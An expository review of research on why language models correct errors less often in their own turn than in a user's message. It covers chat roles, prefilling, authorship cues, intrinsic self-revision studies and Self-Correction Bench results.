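# Self-correction blind spots in language models judging their own outputs

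## How a conversation shows a model who wrote what

Language models often fail to correct a mistake in their own earlier output, yet correct the same mistake when a user makes it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) gives a simple example. A user asks for 1 + 1, and the experimenter starts the model's reply with "The answer is 3." and lets the model continue. The model ends its turn without adding anything. When the user's message contains both the question and "The answer is 3.", the model replies that this is incorrect and gives 2.

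The self-correction blind spot is a model's tendency to correct an error in its own output less often than the same error in a user's message. On Tsui's measure, the blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open-source models. An error is internal if it appears in the model's own turn and external if it appears in someone else's. Understanding why a model treats the same error differently in the two cases requires knowing what a conversation looks like to the model.

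### One sequence of tokens

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. A reply of 300 tokens takes 300 such steps. Each step depends on all the text so far, including the reply's earlier tokens, so a wrong token becomes input for everything after it. The model cannot delete that token and can only correct it by writing more text. These corrections tend to begin with a correction marker, a word such as "Wait" or "However".

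Models learn to track who wrote what in two stages. In pretraining, the model predicts existing text. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) point out in *From Simulation to Enaction* that it never encounters the consequences of its own output at this stage, so nothing teaches it to tell its own words from anyone else's. Post-training then turns the predictor into an assistant, typically by training it to produce only the assistant's side of a dialogue, which sets that side apart from the rest.

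A model receives the separate messages of a conversation as one long sequence. A chat template, a formatting rule that comes with each model, joins the messages and puts a header before each to name its role. *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026) describes the four usual roles. The system role holds instructions and constraints; the user role holds input from outside; the assistant role holds the model's earlier outputs, including its reasoning and chosen actions; and the tool role holds results from programs the model has called. Each message has exactly one role. The available roles vary somewhat between models. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) note in *The Self-Correction Illusion* that Gemma 3, for example, has no tool role.

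A turn is the text under one such header. The model's turn starts when the software writes the assistant header and ends when the model produces a closing token. The model produced only that token after "The answer is 3."

Since the whole conversation is text, whoever controls the software can write into the model's turn, a practice called prefilling. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, a guide for developers using the company's Claude models, recommended it as a convenience. The developer supplies the first words of a reply, such as the opening of a data file, and the model continues from there. Experimenters use prefilling to plant errors. Most closed models do not permit it, which is why Tsui worked mainly with open ones, and the number that do has been shrinking. Anthropic (2026) announced in its June release notes that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos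 5 return an error when a request contains a prefilled reply. Evidence from prefilling therefore comes mostly from open models and older closed ones.

An experimenter can also show an output to the same model in a fresh context, meaning a new conversation. The model's parameters are the same as before, but the new conversation contains nothing from the earlier one except what the experimenter pastes in.

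### Whose text, and whose mistake

Text is on-policy if the tested model generated it and off-policy if it came from any other source. The terms come from reinforcement learning, where a policy is the rule by which a system chooses its actions. A language model's policy is its set of next-token probabilities. An error in the text is called planted if the experimenters inserted it and genuine if the model made it on its own.

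Planted errors are usually off-policy, even when they look natural. One of Tsui's datasets consists of mistakes that language models made while solving mathematics problems, but these are still planted errors for a model that did not write those solutions. Planting lets the experimenter put the same error in the model's turn and in the user's, and know exactly where it is, but the model under test may never have made that mistake itself.

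Reasoning models are trained to write a long chain of working before they answer, normally inside their own turn. A model can make a mistake in this working and withdraw it before the user sees an answer, so the final reply alone does not show how many errors the model made. Some models, such as those in the Qwen3 family, can run with or without this working, which lets experimenters compare the two modes in a single model.

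### No signature on the text

Nothing in a sequence of tokens records who produced it. A standard language model computes the same internal states for a given sequence whether it generated the last sentence itself or someone else typed it. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the context as a store that keeps every turn word for word in the same form, where only the role header distinguishes one entry from another.

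There is a partial exception outside the model. According to Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, the blocks that contain Claude's reasoning carry a cryptographic token confirming that Claude generated them. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* adds that, on some newer models, the company's interface also checks whether the conversation before such a block has changed. The interface runs these checks on the incoming request. They protect the reasoning but don't give the model a way to verify that it wrote a given sentence in an ordinary reply.

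A model therefore has to infer authorship, and it has roughly three things to go on.

The most direct cue to who wrote a text is its position in the conversation. Text under the assistant header is implicitly attributed to the model, without anyone stating who wrote it. To test how far models pick up on this cue, Li and colleagues placed the same short, neutral texts in assistant, user and system messages across 25 open-weight models. In 13 of them, the internal representations distinguished the assistant version from the other two. Only seven could use the difference to answer the question "Who wrote the message before this question?", even though the threshold was low. A model passed if it answered "you" at least 10 percentage points more often for assistant messages than for the others. Qwen3.8-27B, one of the clearer cases, gave "you" a probability of 0.77 for assistant messages and at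 most 0.07 for the rest.

The experimenters had supplied all of these texts, so "you" was the right answer about the label, regardless of who composed the words. The cue can also depend on small formatting details. Qwen's template puts an empty reasoning block into earlier assistant messages. When Li and colleagues left it out with reasoning switched off, the probability of "you" fell from 0.79 to 0.10.

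The turn in which a message appears can affect a model's behaviour even when nobody asks who wrote it. In a number-guessing game from the same study, one message announces that its writer has chosen the secret number. The model should wait for a guess if that message is in the assistant's turn, and start guessing if it is in the user's turn. Several of the models, but not all, played the role that the header implied.

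The next cue is explicit attribution. A user can paste a paragraph and add "this is your answer from yesterday" or "a colleague wrote this". The attribution can be false, and it can conflict with where the text appears, as when a user quotes text in their own message and says the model wrote it.

The last cue is familiarity, and the evidence on it is mixed. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave ten models texts written by the same ten and asked each model whether it was the author. Always answering "no" would have been right 90% of the time. The models averaged 82.1% on texts of about 100 words and 72.3% on texts of about 500, so they did worse on the longer texts. When asked to pick the author from a list of the ten, they were right 10 to 11% of the time, about the same as guessing, and nearly all of their picks were models from the GPT and Claude families. *AwarenessBench*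 (2026), a collection of tests of such abilities, aptly calls the task "amnesic authorship attribution", since the model has no memory of writing the text and can only use statistical regularities.

Asvin G. and Lindsey found a much stronger signal by measuring entropy instead of asking models who wrote the text. Entropy is low when a model puts nearly all its probability on a few next tokens and high when it spreads that probability widely. Five models each read replies to the same 20 prompts, some their own and some by the other four, and every model had its lowest entropy on its own text. Placing the text in the assistant's turn lowered entropy further, so role and familiarity each contributed. The effect was close to absent in models of about 2 billion parameters and clearest at about 70 billion.

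These results are compatible. A model's predictions can shift on familiar text even when the model cannot report that the text is familiar. Asvin G. and Lindsey examined explicit reports in only one model, and those reports relied on a different internal mechanism from the shift in predictions. Their models are well behind the current frontier and their prompts were simple, so how strong the effect is in today's systems is unknown.

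Familiarity matters for planted errors because a prefilled sentence may be one the model would be unlikely to write. In an experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), the researcher forced a random word into Claude's reply and then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude models typically called it an accident. But when the researcher first inserted a representation of that word into the model's earlier internal activity, Claude Opus 4.1 more often accepted the word as intended. So the assistant header doesn't by itself determine whether a model treats text as its own, and an outlandish planted error may seem foreign to a model in a way that its own mistakes would not. However, the model in the opening example did not correct the 3, even though that error was extremely outlandish.

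### Four reasons why an error may stand

Suppose a model's working contains the line 5 × 16 = 96, an example from Chen and colleagues. The correct value is 80, but the model finishes its reply without mentioning the line again. At least four things may have happened.

A model may leave its own error uncorrected because it can't recognise it. If so, it should do no better when a user makes the same mistake. Tsui compared internal errors (the model's own) with external errors (the user's) to separate this case from the others. If a model corrects a multiplication error in a user's message, it can evidently do the multiplication.

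The model may be able to recognise the error but not check for it. It continues with whatever is likely to come next, and after a finished line of arithmetic that is usually the next line rather than a second multiplication of 5 by 16. Tsui divides this possibility further, into a failure that depends on the role of the text and the lack of a trigger, such as the word "Wait", that would prompt the model to check.

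The model may also detect internally that 96 is wrong but continue the text as if it were right. The text would look the same if the model had not checked. Asking the model whether the line is correct does not settle which happened, because the question may itself prompt the check. To tell the difference, an observer would have to look at the model's internal activity from before the question.

The model may also work around the error without mentioning it. Chen and colleagues report that models often derive the right final answer but leave the wrong line uncorrected. In their view, such a model can verify the claim but lacks "addressability", the ability to treat the claim as a separate object that it can reject. Someone who reads only the final answer won't notice the error, which will carry over if anyone uses the intermediate value in another calculation.

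Published correction rates are also hard to compare because a model can work around an error without mentioning it. Chen and colleagues count a correction only if the model names the wrong claim and rejects it, whereas Tsui counts a success whenever the model reaches the correct final answer despite the error. A model that ignores the 96 and finishes with the right total therefore fails Chen's measure but passes Tsui's.

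A model may leave a mistake in its own reply, then correct it when it appears in a user's message or a fresh context. The correction does not settle whether the model had task-time knowledge of the mistake, which is information about an error that the model had, in usable form, while it was producing the output. Because the correction happens in a separate run, with the finished mistake already there to read, it may show only that the model can work out the error when shown the text.

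## Asking a model to revise its own answer without outside help

The simplest way to test whether a model catches its own mistakes is to ask it to check its answer. This is called intrinsic self-correction when the model gets no outside information about whether the answer is right, such as an answer key, search results or the output of a program that runs its code. Early results looked very good, but on reasoning tasks much of the gain came from information that a model would not normally have. Newer evidence is mixed, and simple arithmetic helps explain why.

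### The first claims

In *Self-Refine* (2023), Madaan, Tandon and colleagues used three prompts to have one model write an answer, comment specifically on it, and revise it using those comments. They repeated the last two steps up to four times, keeping all earlier drafts and comments in the model's context. Across seven tasks, GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 improved by about 20 percentage points on average.

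The gains varied widely between tasks. GPT-4's preference rate for dialogue replies rose from 25.4 to 74.6. On grade-school maths problems, GPT-4 went from 92.9 to 93.1, ChatGPT went from 74.8 to 75.0, and GPT-3.5 stayed at 64.1. Madaan and colleagues attributed the small maths gains to the models' comments on their own answers, since ChatGPT commented that everything looked good on 94% of the problems. When the models revised only the wrong answers, GPT-3.5 gained 4.8 points and ChatGPT gained 1.4.

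*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) applied a similar idea to agents, models that act in an environment over many steps. After a failed attempt, the model writes a short reflection on what went wrong, keeps it in memory and tries again. The loop ends when an evaluator accepts the result. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, the reported gain was 20%. But in that test the evaluator compared each answer with the correct one, and the model received the result.

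One of the other experiments used a simple rule instead of an answer key. In AlfWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-only simulation, the rule flagged an attempt if the agent took more than 30 actions or kept repeating an action that got the same response. With that rule, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks. But the simulation still responded to every action, so the agent had a good deal of outside information about how it was doing. Neither experiment tests intrinsic self-correction.

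### What the correct labels were doing

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, repeated this kind of experiment with and without the correct answers. The model answered a question, wrote feedback on its answer, then answered again with the feedback in view, for at most two rounds. In the version with the correct answers, the experimenters stopped as soon as the model was right.

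Stopping the loop once the answer is correct helps in two ways. The model can't abandon a correct answer, because it is never asked to revise one. Each time the loop continues, the model also in effect learns that its last answer was wrong, which rules out an option on a multiple-choice question.

The table gives accuracy in percent. GSM8K is the set of grade-school maths problems, and CommonSenseQA consists of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

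| Model | Test | First answer | After round 1 | After round 2 | With correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA | 26.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4 | HotpotQA | 49.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 | 59.0 |
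| GPT-4-Turbo | GSM8K | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 | not tested |
| GPT-4-Turbo | CommonSenseQA | 84.0 | 81.5 | 83.0 | not tested |
| Llama-2 70B | GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 | not tested |
| Llama-2 70B | CommonSenseQA | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 | not tested |

Without labels, every model ended with a lower score than it started with. Some of the drops are small in absolute terms. Only GPT-3.5 answered the full maths and commonsense tests, while the others answered 200 questions from each, so GPT-4's first-round loss on maths amounts to eight questions.

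GPT-3.5's collapse on CommonSenseQA was probably due as much to the prompt as to the model. The prompt told the model to find problems with its answer, which implies that there are some, and the test's wrong options tend to look somewhat relevant. With a prompt that asked the model to verify its answer and explain, Llama-2 fell only to 58.0% on maths in the first round, and GPT-4-Turbo only to 91.0%. None of the three prompts that Huang and colleagues tried on these two models improved their scores.

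One of their GPT-3.5 transcripts shows a revision that worked. In the question, a host needs 0.75 gift bags per guest because a quarter of the guests won't come. The model took a quarter off the 16 guests and then also multiplied by 0.75, which gave 9 bags and a cost of $18. On review, it called its use of the 0.75 figure a mistake, multiplied the 16 guests by three quarters only once, and got 12 bags and $24. In another transcript, the model correctly calculated that a man who eats two yogurts a day, at four for $5, spends $75 in 30 days. When asked to find problems with its answer, it began by saying that this calculation contained a mistake.

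They also found a fault in the prompts for one *Self-Refine* task, which was to write text that included every one of 20 to 30 given words. The first prompt never clearly said that all the words had to appear, but the feedback prompt did. In their view, revision helped partly because the feedback prompt supplied the missing instruction. When the first prompt asked for all the words, GPT-3.5 covered 81.8% of them on its first attempt, and revision lowered this to 75.1%.

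Another problem is that revision takes several model calls, which could instead produce independent answers for a majority vote. The study compared voting with a related method, in which copies of a model debate each other. With nine responses each, debate scored 83.0% on GSM8K and voting scored 88.2%.

These models are all several generations old, so their scores are mostly of historical interest. But the points about labels, prompts and cost still apply to any new claim of this kind.

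### Finding a mistake and repairing it

A failed revision can mean that the model did not find the mistake, or that it found the mistake but could not repair it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested finding and repairing separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to tasks such as sorting words alphabetically or doing multi-step arithmetic, and marked the first wrong step in each. In one solution, the model drops "hypochlorite" at the fourth step of sorting a list of four words.

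Five models then had to name the first wrong step, or state that there was none. The best, GPT-4, was right 52.87% of the time, and GPT-3.5-Turbo never reached 15% overall. The mistakes were obvious enough that human annotators without special expertise marked them on four of the five tasks, with agreement of at least 0.979, where 1 is perfect. When the models checked more thoroughly, by reasoning about each step separately, they more often reported mistakes in solutions that had none.

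The model was much better at repairing mistakes. When Tyen and colleagues gave it the true location of the mistake, performance rose on all five tasks, with little harm to answers that had been right. They concluded that finding mistakes is the bottleneck. But the true location is outside information. It conveys everything a correct label would about the answer, and also identifies the faulty step.

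The distinction between finding and repairing errors may be less clear than this suggests. Madaan and colleagues had manually examined 35 cases in which refinement failed. The feedback mislocated the error in 33% of them and proposed an unsuitable fix in 61%. Some of these cases involved speeding up slow programs, which may contain no mistake to locate, so the two results do not directly conflict.

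Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed the field up to May 2024 in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and applied a stricter standard than most of the papers had used. They considered a test fair only if it started from the best first answer the model could give with the information available, and used nothing that would be missing in practice. By this standard, no study had reliably shown that prompting alone lets a model correct itself on general tasks. They found that self-correction did work with reliable external feedback, such as the output of a program, and after fine-tuning on a large amount of data, which changes the model itself. It also worked on a few unusually favourable tasks, such as those where the answer consists of many items that the model can check separately.

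### When a second look pays

Suppose a model gets a share *a* of its first answers right. On revision it repairs a share *f* of the wrong answers and damages a share *b* of the right ones. Its new accuracy is

*a*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *a*)*f*

Suppose a model first answers a fraction *a* of questions correctly. When it revises, it changes a fraction *b* of its right answers to wrong ones and corrects a fraction *f* of its wrong answers. Its accuracy is then *a*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *a*)*f*, where the first term is the share of questions it still gets right and the second is the share it repairs. Revision therefore helps only if (1 − *a*)*f* is greater than *ab*.

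Suppose a model revising its answers corrects 30% of the wrong ones and spoils 5% of the right ones. On 1,000 questions with a starting accuracy of 0.90, it corrects 30 of the 100 wrong answers and spoils 45 of the 900 right ones, so accuracy falls to 0.885. With a starting accuracy of 0.50, it corrects 150 and spoils 25, so accuracy rises to 0.625. The break-even accuracy, above which revision hurts, is *f* / (*f* + *b*), where *f* is the fraction of wrong answers corrected and *b* is the fraction of right answers spoiled. Here it is about 0.857. If the rates stayed constant, further rounds would move accuracy closer to that value from either side.

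In the formula, correct labels set *b* to zero, so accuracy can only stay the same or rise. The formula also implies that when GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA fell from 75.8% to 38.1% in one round, the model must have abandoned nearly half of its right answers, if not more.

The invented model is six times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one, so it distinguishes them fairly well, but it still loses accuracy if it starts at 0.90. Huang and colleagues concluded that models cannot properly judge their own reasoning. GPT-4's fall on maths from 95.5% to 91.5% doesn't establish that, since a repair rate of 0.30 and a damage rate of 0.056 would produce the same fall. Better evidence is that GPT-3.5, over two rounds on maths, changed more right answers to wrong than wrong to right, though it also started with about three times as many right answers as wrong ones.

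*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) gives the same formula and reports the counts it requires for several open-weight models. The break-even column in the table below applies the formula to those counts. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage.

| Model and test | First accuracy | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers damaged | Break-even accuracy | Revised accuracy |
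|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | 65% | 43.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | 92% | 86.1% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 20.7% | 1.4% | 94% | 87.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 87% | 88.2% |

Llama-3.1-70B comes very close to the invented case, since it corrected 122 wrong answers and spoiled 159 correct ones. Llama-3.1-8B has the largest gain in the table despite having by far the highest damage rate. It gained only because its initial accuracy was so low.

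On a yes-or-no test, changing a wrong answer always corrects it. Llama-3.1-70B changed 35% of its wrong answers and 5% of its right ones, so it was more likely to change an answer that was wrong. The model need not have found a mistake to do this. A model is likely to change its answer most often on questions it finds hard, which are also the ones it tends to get wrong.

Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and test, including 20 of the 28 on BoolQ. The wording of the request also affected the results. Zhang gave 11 models five different instructions for revising the same BoolQ answers. Average accuracy fell under all five, but least under the neutral one. Compared with the neutral instruction, those that pushed the models to switch answers introduced more additional errors than they corrected.

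Some of the figures call for caution. Llama-3.1-8B's 17.4% accuracy on grade-school maths is suspiciously low, given that Huang and colleagues got 62% from the larger but older Llama-2. Qwen3-4B, another model in Zhang's set, starts at only 10%. One possible explanation is that the scoring program could not read answers in the wrong format, in which case part of the gain from revision would come from better formatting. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) examines this possibility by splitting a change in accuracy into one part due to content and two due to format. Scoring rules can also hide what a model did. For one Olmo model, Zhang found 533 right answers both before and after revision, with no answer changing from right to wrong or wrong to right. The software kept the original answer unless the model explicitly instructed it to make a change, and it kept 432 answers by default.

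### Newer models and more suitable tasks

Results since the survey are more favourable, at least for some tasks. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) introduces CorrectBench, a set of commonsense, maths and programming tests, and concludes that modern models are increasingly capable of genuine self-correction. For example, it reports that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scores high at first and still improves with repeated refinement, though later rounds help less. Some of the methods it compares use web search, so its overall conclusion is not based on intrinsic self-correction alone.

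Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, looked for tasks that give a second pass something definite to do. Their clearest case is Boolean satisfiability, in which the model must assign true or false to each variable in a formula so that every clause holds. Such an assignment can be very hard to find but is mechanical to check. Self-correction removed about two-thirds of the errors on average. The accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 75.64% to 93.59%, and that of Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite from 60.68% to 82.91%.

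On these problems, revision changed at most 2.1% of all answers from right to wrong, and none for Claude Haiku 4.5. A model that solved each problem again would probably have gotten some of its right answers wrong, so the low rate suggests that the models were checking their existing answers.

Self-correction helped less on the other tests. On the multiple-choice part of a difficult reasoning benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell from 35.0% to 34.5%. The net change was small because the model corrected about a fifth of its wrong answers but abandoned more than a third of its right ones. In the word game Codenames, it replaced its clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell. Stav and colleagues had two other models rate how checkable each type of reasoning problem was, and the ratings had a correlation of 0.65 with the gain from self-correction.

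Accuracy can also rise when a model changes its answers more or less at random, which it would be odd to call self-correction. On expert-level multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 11.0% to 13.5%, although it dropped 77% of its right answers and fixed 12% of its wrong ones. At those rates, revision raises the accuracy of any model that starts below about 14%.

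Stronger models have less room to improve through revision. Gemini 3 Pro Preview went from 97% to 100% on satisfiability but gained only one or two points on the reasoning benchmark. It and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite are the newest models in these studies, and both are behind the strongest systems of autumn 2026. At 97% accuracy and a repair rate of 0.30, revision raises accuracy only if the model changes fewer than 1% of its right answers to wrong ones. Reasoning models may also have already revised their answers while working them out.

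Models may correct a smaller share of their errors as they improve. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, calls this the "Accuracy-Correction Paradox". On 500 of the harder GSM8K problems, DeepSeek-Chat was right 94% of the time and corrected 16.7% of its errors. GPT-3.5 was right 66.4% of the time and corrected 26.8% of its errors, and Claude 3 Haiku was right 70.4% of the time and corrected 29.1%. Li argues that a strong model makes few calculation errors, so its remaining errors are mostly misreadings and faulty logic, which are harder to correct.

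The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. DeepSeek-Chat made only 30 errors and corrected five, and the confidence intervals of the three models overlap. The models themselves sorted their errors into types. Li also asked the models to revise only wrong answers, so we can't tell how often revision would have made correct answers wrong, or whether it would have helped overall.

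In the same study, when asked whether a wrong solution was correct, GPT-3.5 called it incorrect 81.5% of the time and Claude 3 Haiku only 10.1%, yet Haiku corrected a slightly larger share of its own errors. Haiku may have corrected them by solving the problems again, without identifying what was wrong. GPT-3.5's high figure is hard to interpret because a model that called every solution incorrect would score 100%.

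Li also reports that telling a model where the error is hurts every model, but DeepSeek-Chat corrected eight errors with hints and five without. The reported harm seems to contradict Tyen and colleagues, though Li's hints came from the model's own attempt to find the error and may often have been wrong.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies can show a self-correction blind spot on its own, because each measures how often a model corrects its own errors but not how often it corrects the same errors in a user's message. Suppose a model corrects 30% of its own errors when asked to revise. If it would also correct 30% of them in a user's message, it is weak at finding errors of that kind. If it would correct 90% of them there, there is a 60-point gap to explain.

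Tyen and colleagues come closest to a hint about the other rate. PaLM 2 wrote all the solutions, so four of the five models were looking for another model's mistakes, and they still did poorly. This suggests that a good part of the failure, at least in models of that period, has nothing to do with authorship. The result doesn't measure the blind spot, because those four models never had to find the same mistakes in their own work. PaLM 2 did judge its own solutions, but any difference between its results and GPT-4's could come from ability rather than authorship.

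It isn't always clear that the model had reason to treat the answer as its own. Li's prompt for correcting errors presented the solution in a new message as "your previous solution". The prompt for detecting errors presented it only as a solution to a maths problem, with no author named, so Claude 3 Haiku's 10.1% is a result about text it wasn't told was its own.

Asking a model to revise its answer also prompts it to check for errors, and the model in the 1 + 1 example had no such prompt. A model could do well in every experiment in this section and still fail to correct its own errors when nobody asks it to.

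## Placing the same mistake in the model's turn or the user's turn

Tsui's Self-Correction Bench provides the comparison missing from the revision experiments. Its results show a large gap between internal and external errors, but the two conditions differ in more than who appears to have made the mistake.

### The two conditions

Each test item is a question and a wrong answer, usually with the working that leads to it. In the internal condition, Tsui prefills the model's turn with the wrong answer and lets the model continue. In the external condition, the same wrong answer follows the question in the user's message, and the model replies in a new turn. Tsui does not tell the model to check anything in either condition.

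When a model corrects an error in the user's message but not the same error in its own turn, Tsui calls this a failure of activation rather than of knowledge. He argues that measuring it requires planted errors. A model can't correct many of its genuine errors even when they appear in the user's message, so leaving those uncorrected doesn't show that it failed to use what it knows.

### Three sets of errors

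The first dataset, SCLI5 ("Self-Correct Like I am 5"), has 286 items that need no working. The model adds or subtracts small numbers in 40 of them, names the letter before or after another in 104, and picks the larger or smaller of two numbers in 142. The planted answers are off by one in the first two types, and in the comparisons they are the other number. The comparisons make up about half of the items and have only two possible answers, so the model can correct those errors by switching.

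GSM8K-SC has 1,313 items based on the GSM8K grade-school maths problems. For each item, GPT-4.1 rewrote a correct solution to put a mistake in one chosen step. The mistake could be a misreading of the problem, a bad plan or an error in carrying out a good plan. Gemini 2.5 Flash then followed the faulty working to confirm that it led to a wrong answer.

The 448 items in PRM800K-SC are harder problems, each with a solution in which a language model made a mistake on its own. One problem is to count the ways five Democrats, five Republicans and an independent can sit around a circular table if each party sits together. The solution correctly gives two ways to arrange the three groups, but it gives 60 ways to order the five Democrats instead of 120, and makes the same mistake for the Republicans. Its final answer is 7,200 seatings instead of 28,800. To correct it, a model that continues from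 there has to find the wrong step or solve the problem again.

Tsui had the models always choose the most probable next token, which removes most of the randomness from the results, and limited each reply to 1,024 tokens. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether each reply reached the right final answer. Tsui also reviewed 100 samples from each dataset by hand. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 all gave the same verdict on 95.0% of 238 samples.

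### Turning two accuracies into one number

The formula for the blind spot is

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy on internal errors / accuracy on external errors)

Accuracy here is the share of items on which the model reaches the right answer despite the error. A blind spot of 1 means the model corrects some errors in the user's message but none in its own turn. A value of 0 means it does equally well in both, and a negative value means it does better in its own turn. If the model corrects no errors in the user's message, the ratio is undefined and Tsui sets the blind spot to 0.

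Claude Sonnet 4 corrected 285 of the 286 trivial SCLI5 errors (99.7%) when they were in the user's message and about 122 (42.7%) when they were in its own turn. The blind spot is therefore 1 − 0.427/0.997, or 57.2%.

The study includes two closed models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The table gives their results in percent, with a column for the plain difference between the two accuracies.

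| Model | Dataset | External accuracy | Internal accuracy | Difference in points | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | SCLI5 | 82.2 | 69.2 | 13.0 | 15.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | GSM8K-SC | 88.4 | 32.8 | 55.6 | 62.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | PRM800K-SC | 38.2 | 8.0 | 30.2 | 78.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | SCLI5 | 99.7 | 42.7 | 57.0 | 57.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | GSM8K-SC | 97.4 | 65.5 | 31.9 | 32.8 |
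| Claude Sonnet 4 | PRM800K-SC | 87.7 | 57.6 | 30.1 | 34.4 |

The blind spot averages 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Haiku is the weaker model, but it did much better than Sonnet at correcting trivial errors in its own turn. Both models are several generations old.

### Results for the open models

The average of 64.5% comes from 14 open non-reasoning models, including Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek, Phi and Mistral models. Tsui describes the effect as consistent across model families and sizes. Most of the models show a statistically significant gap, but its size varies a lot. Llama-3.1-8B has a blind spot of 82.9% on SCLI5, 97.1% on GSM8K-SC and 88.9% on PRM800K-SC. The figures for Llama-3.3-70B are 45.8%, 68.9% and 31.7%.

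A model's results can also differ sharply between datasets. In a check with some randomness in token choice, Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6% of the SCLI5 errors in its own turn but only 24.8% of those in GSM8K-SC. Its blind spot on trivial errors therefore can't be more than about 2%. Qwen3-14B, running without its reasoning mode, showed the opposite pattern, correcting 0.7% of the trivial errors and 27.0% of those in PRM800K-SC, by far the hardest of the three sets.

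It seems odd that a model would fix a faulty count of seating arrangements more readily than a wrong letter of the alphabet. One possible reason is that "The answer is C." looks like a complete reply. The most likely next token may then be the one that ends the turn, which leaves the model no chance to correct the error. If so, SCLI5 partly measures how readily a model ends its turn.

The limit of 1,024 tokens doesn't explain the gap. When Tsui raised the limit to 4,096 on PRM800K-SC, average accuracy on internal errors rose only from 20.0% to 20.6%. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy rose from 47.5% to 50.9% on internal errors and from 77.5% to 93.8% on external errors, so the shorter limit had made its blind spot look smaller than it was.

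The replies to external errors also contained more correction markers, 179.5% more on GSM8K-SC and 73.6% more on PRM800K-SC. These markers include "No", "But" and "However", which are ordinary ways to start disagreeing with someone, so a reply to another person's mistake would probably contain more of them even if the model had checked the working equally carefully in both conditions.

### Logic puzzles and shuffled objects

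To see whether the gap is specific to maths, Tsui used two tasks from the collection of PaLM 2 solutions that Tyen and colleagues had marked for errors. One task is tracking objects as people swap them, and the other is logical deduction. The four non-reasoning models he tested had an average blind spot of 62.8%, close to the figure for maths.

| Model | Task | External accuracy | Internal accuracy | Difference in points | Blind spot |
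|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Object tracking | 24.6 | 7.3 | 17.3 | 70.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Logical deduction | 20.8 | 14.0 | 6.8 | 32.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | Object tracking | 99.6 | 9.6 | 90.0 | 90.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | Logical deduction | 85.4 | 26.2 | 59.2 | 69.3 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | Object tracking | 55.4 | 20.0 | 35.4 | 63.9 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | Logical deduction | 44.9 | 25.5 | 19.4 | 43.2 |
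| Llama-3.3-70B | Object tracking | 93.1 | 12.7 | 80.4 | 86.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Logical deduction | 69.4 | 37.1 | 32.3 | 46.6 |

On object tracking, Qwen3-14B reached the right answer on nearly every problem when the faulty solution was in the user's message, but on fewer than one in ten when it was in the model's own turn. The model could clearly do the task, but it may not have found the faulty step in the user's message, since it could have ignored the solution and tracked the objects from the start.

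### What the ratio hides

The blind spot is a ratio, so it can be large even when the difference in accuracy is small. Llama-3.1-8B on logical deduction and Claude Sonnet 4 on GSM8K-SC both have a blind spot of 32.8%. Claude's accuracy falls from 97.4% to 65.5%, a difference of about 419 problems out of 1,313. Llama's falls from 20.8% to 14.0%, a difference of about 20 problems out of 294. Llama's main difficulty on this task is that it usually can't reach the right answer in either condition.

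The ratio can also rank models misleadingly. On object tracking, Llama-3.1-8B has a larger blind spot than Mistral-Small-24B, but the difference between its two accuracies is only half as large as Mistral's. An average such as 64.5% gives a weak model with a few successes the same weight as a strong model with hundreds. The ratio is still useful because it accounts for how often the model could correct the errors at all, but it should appear next to the two accuracies.

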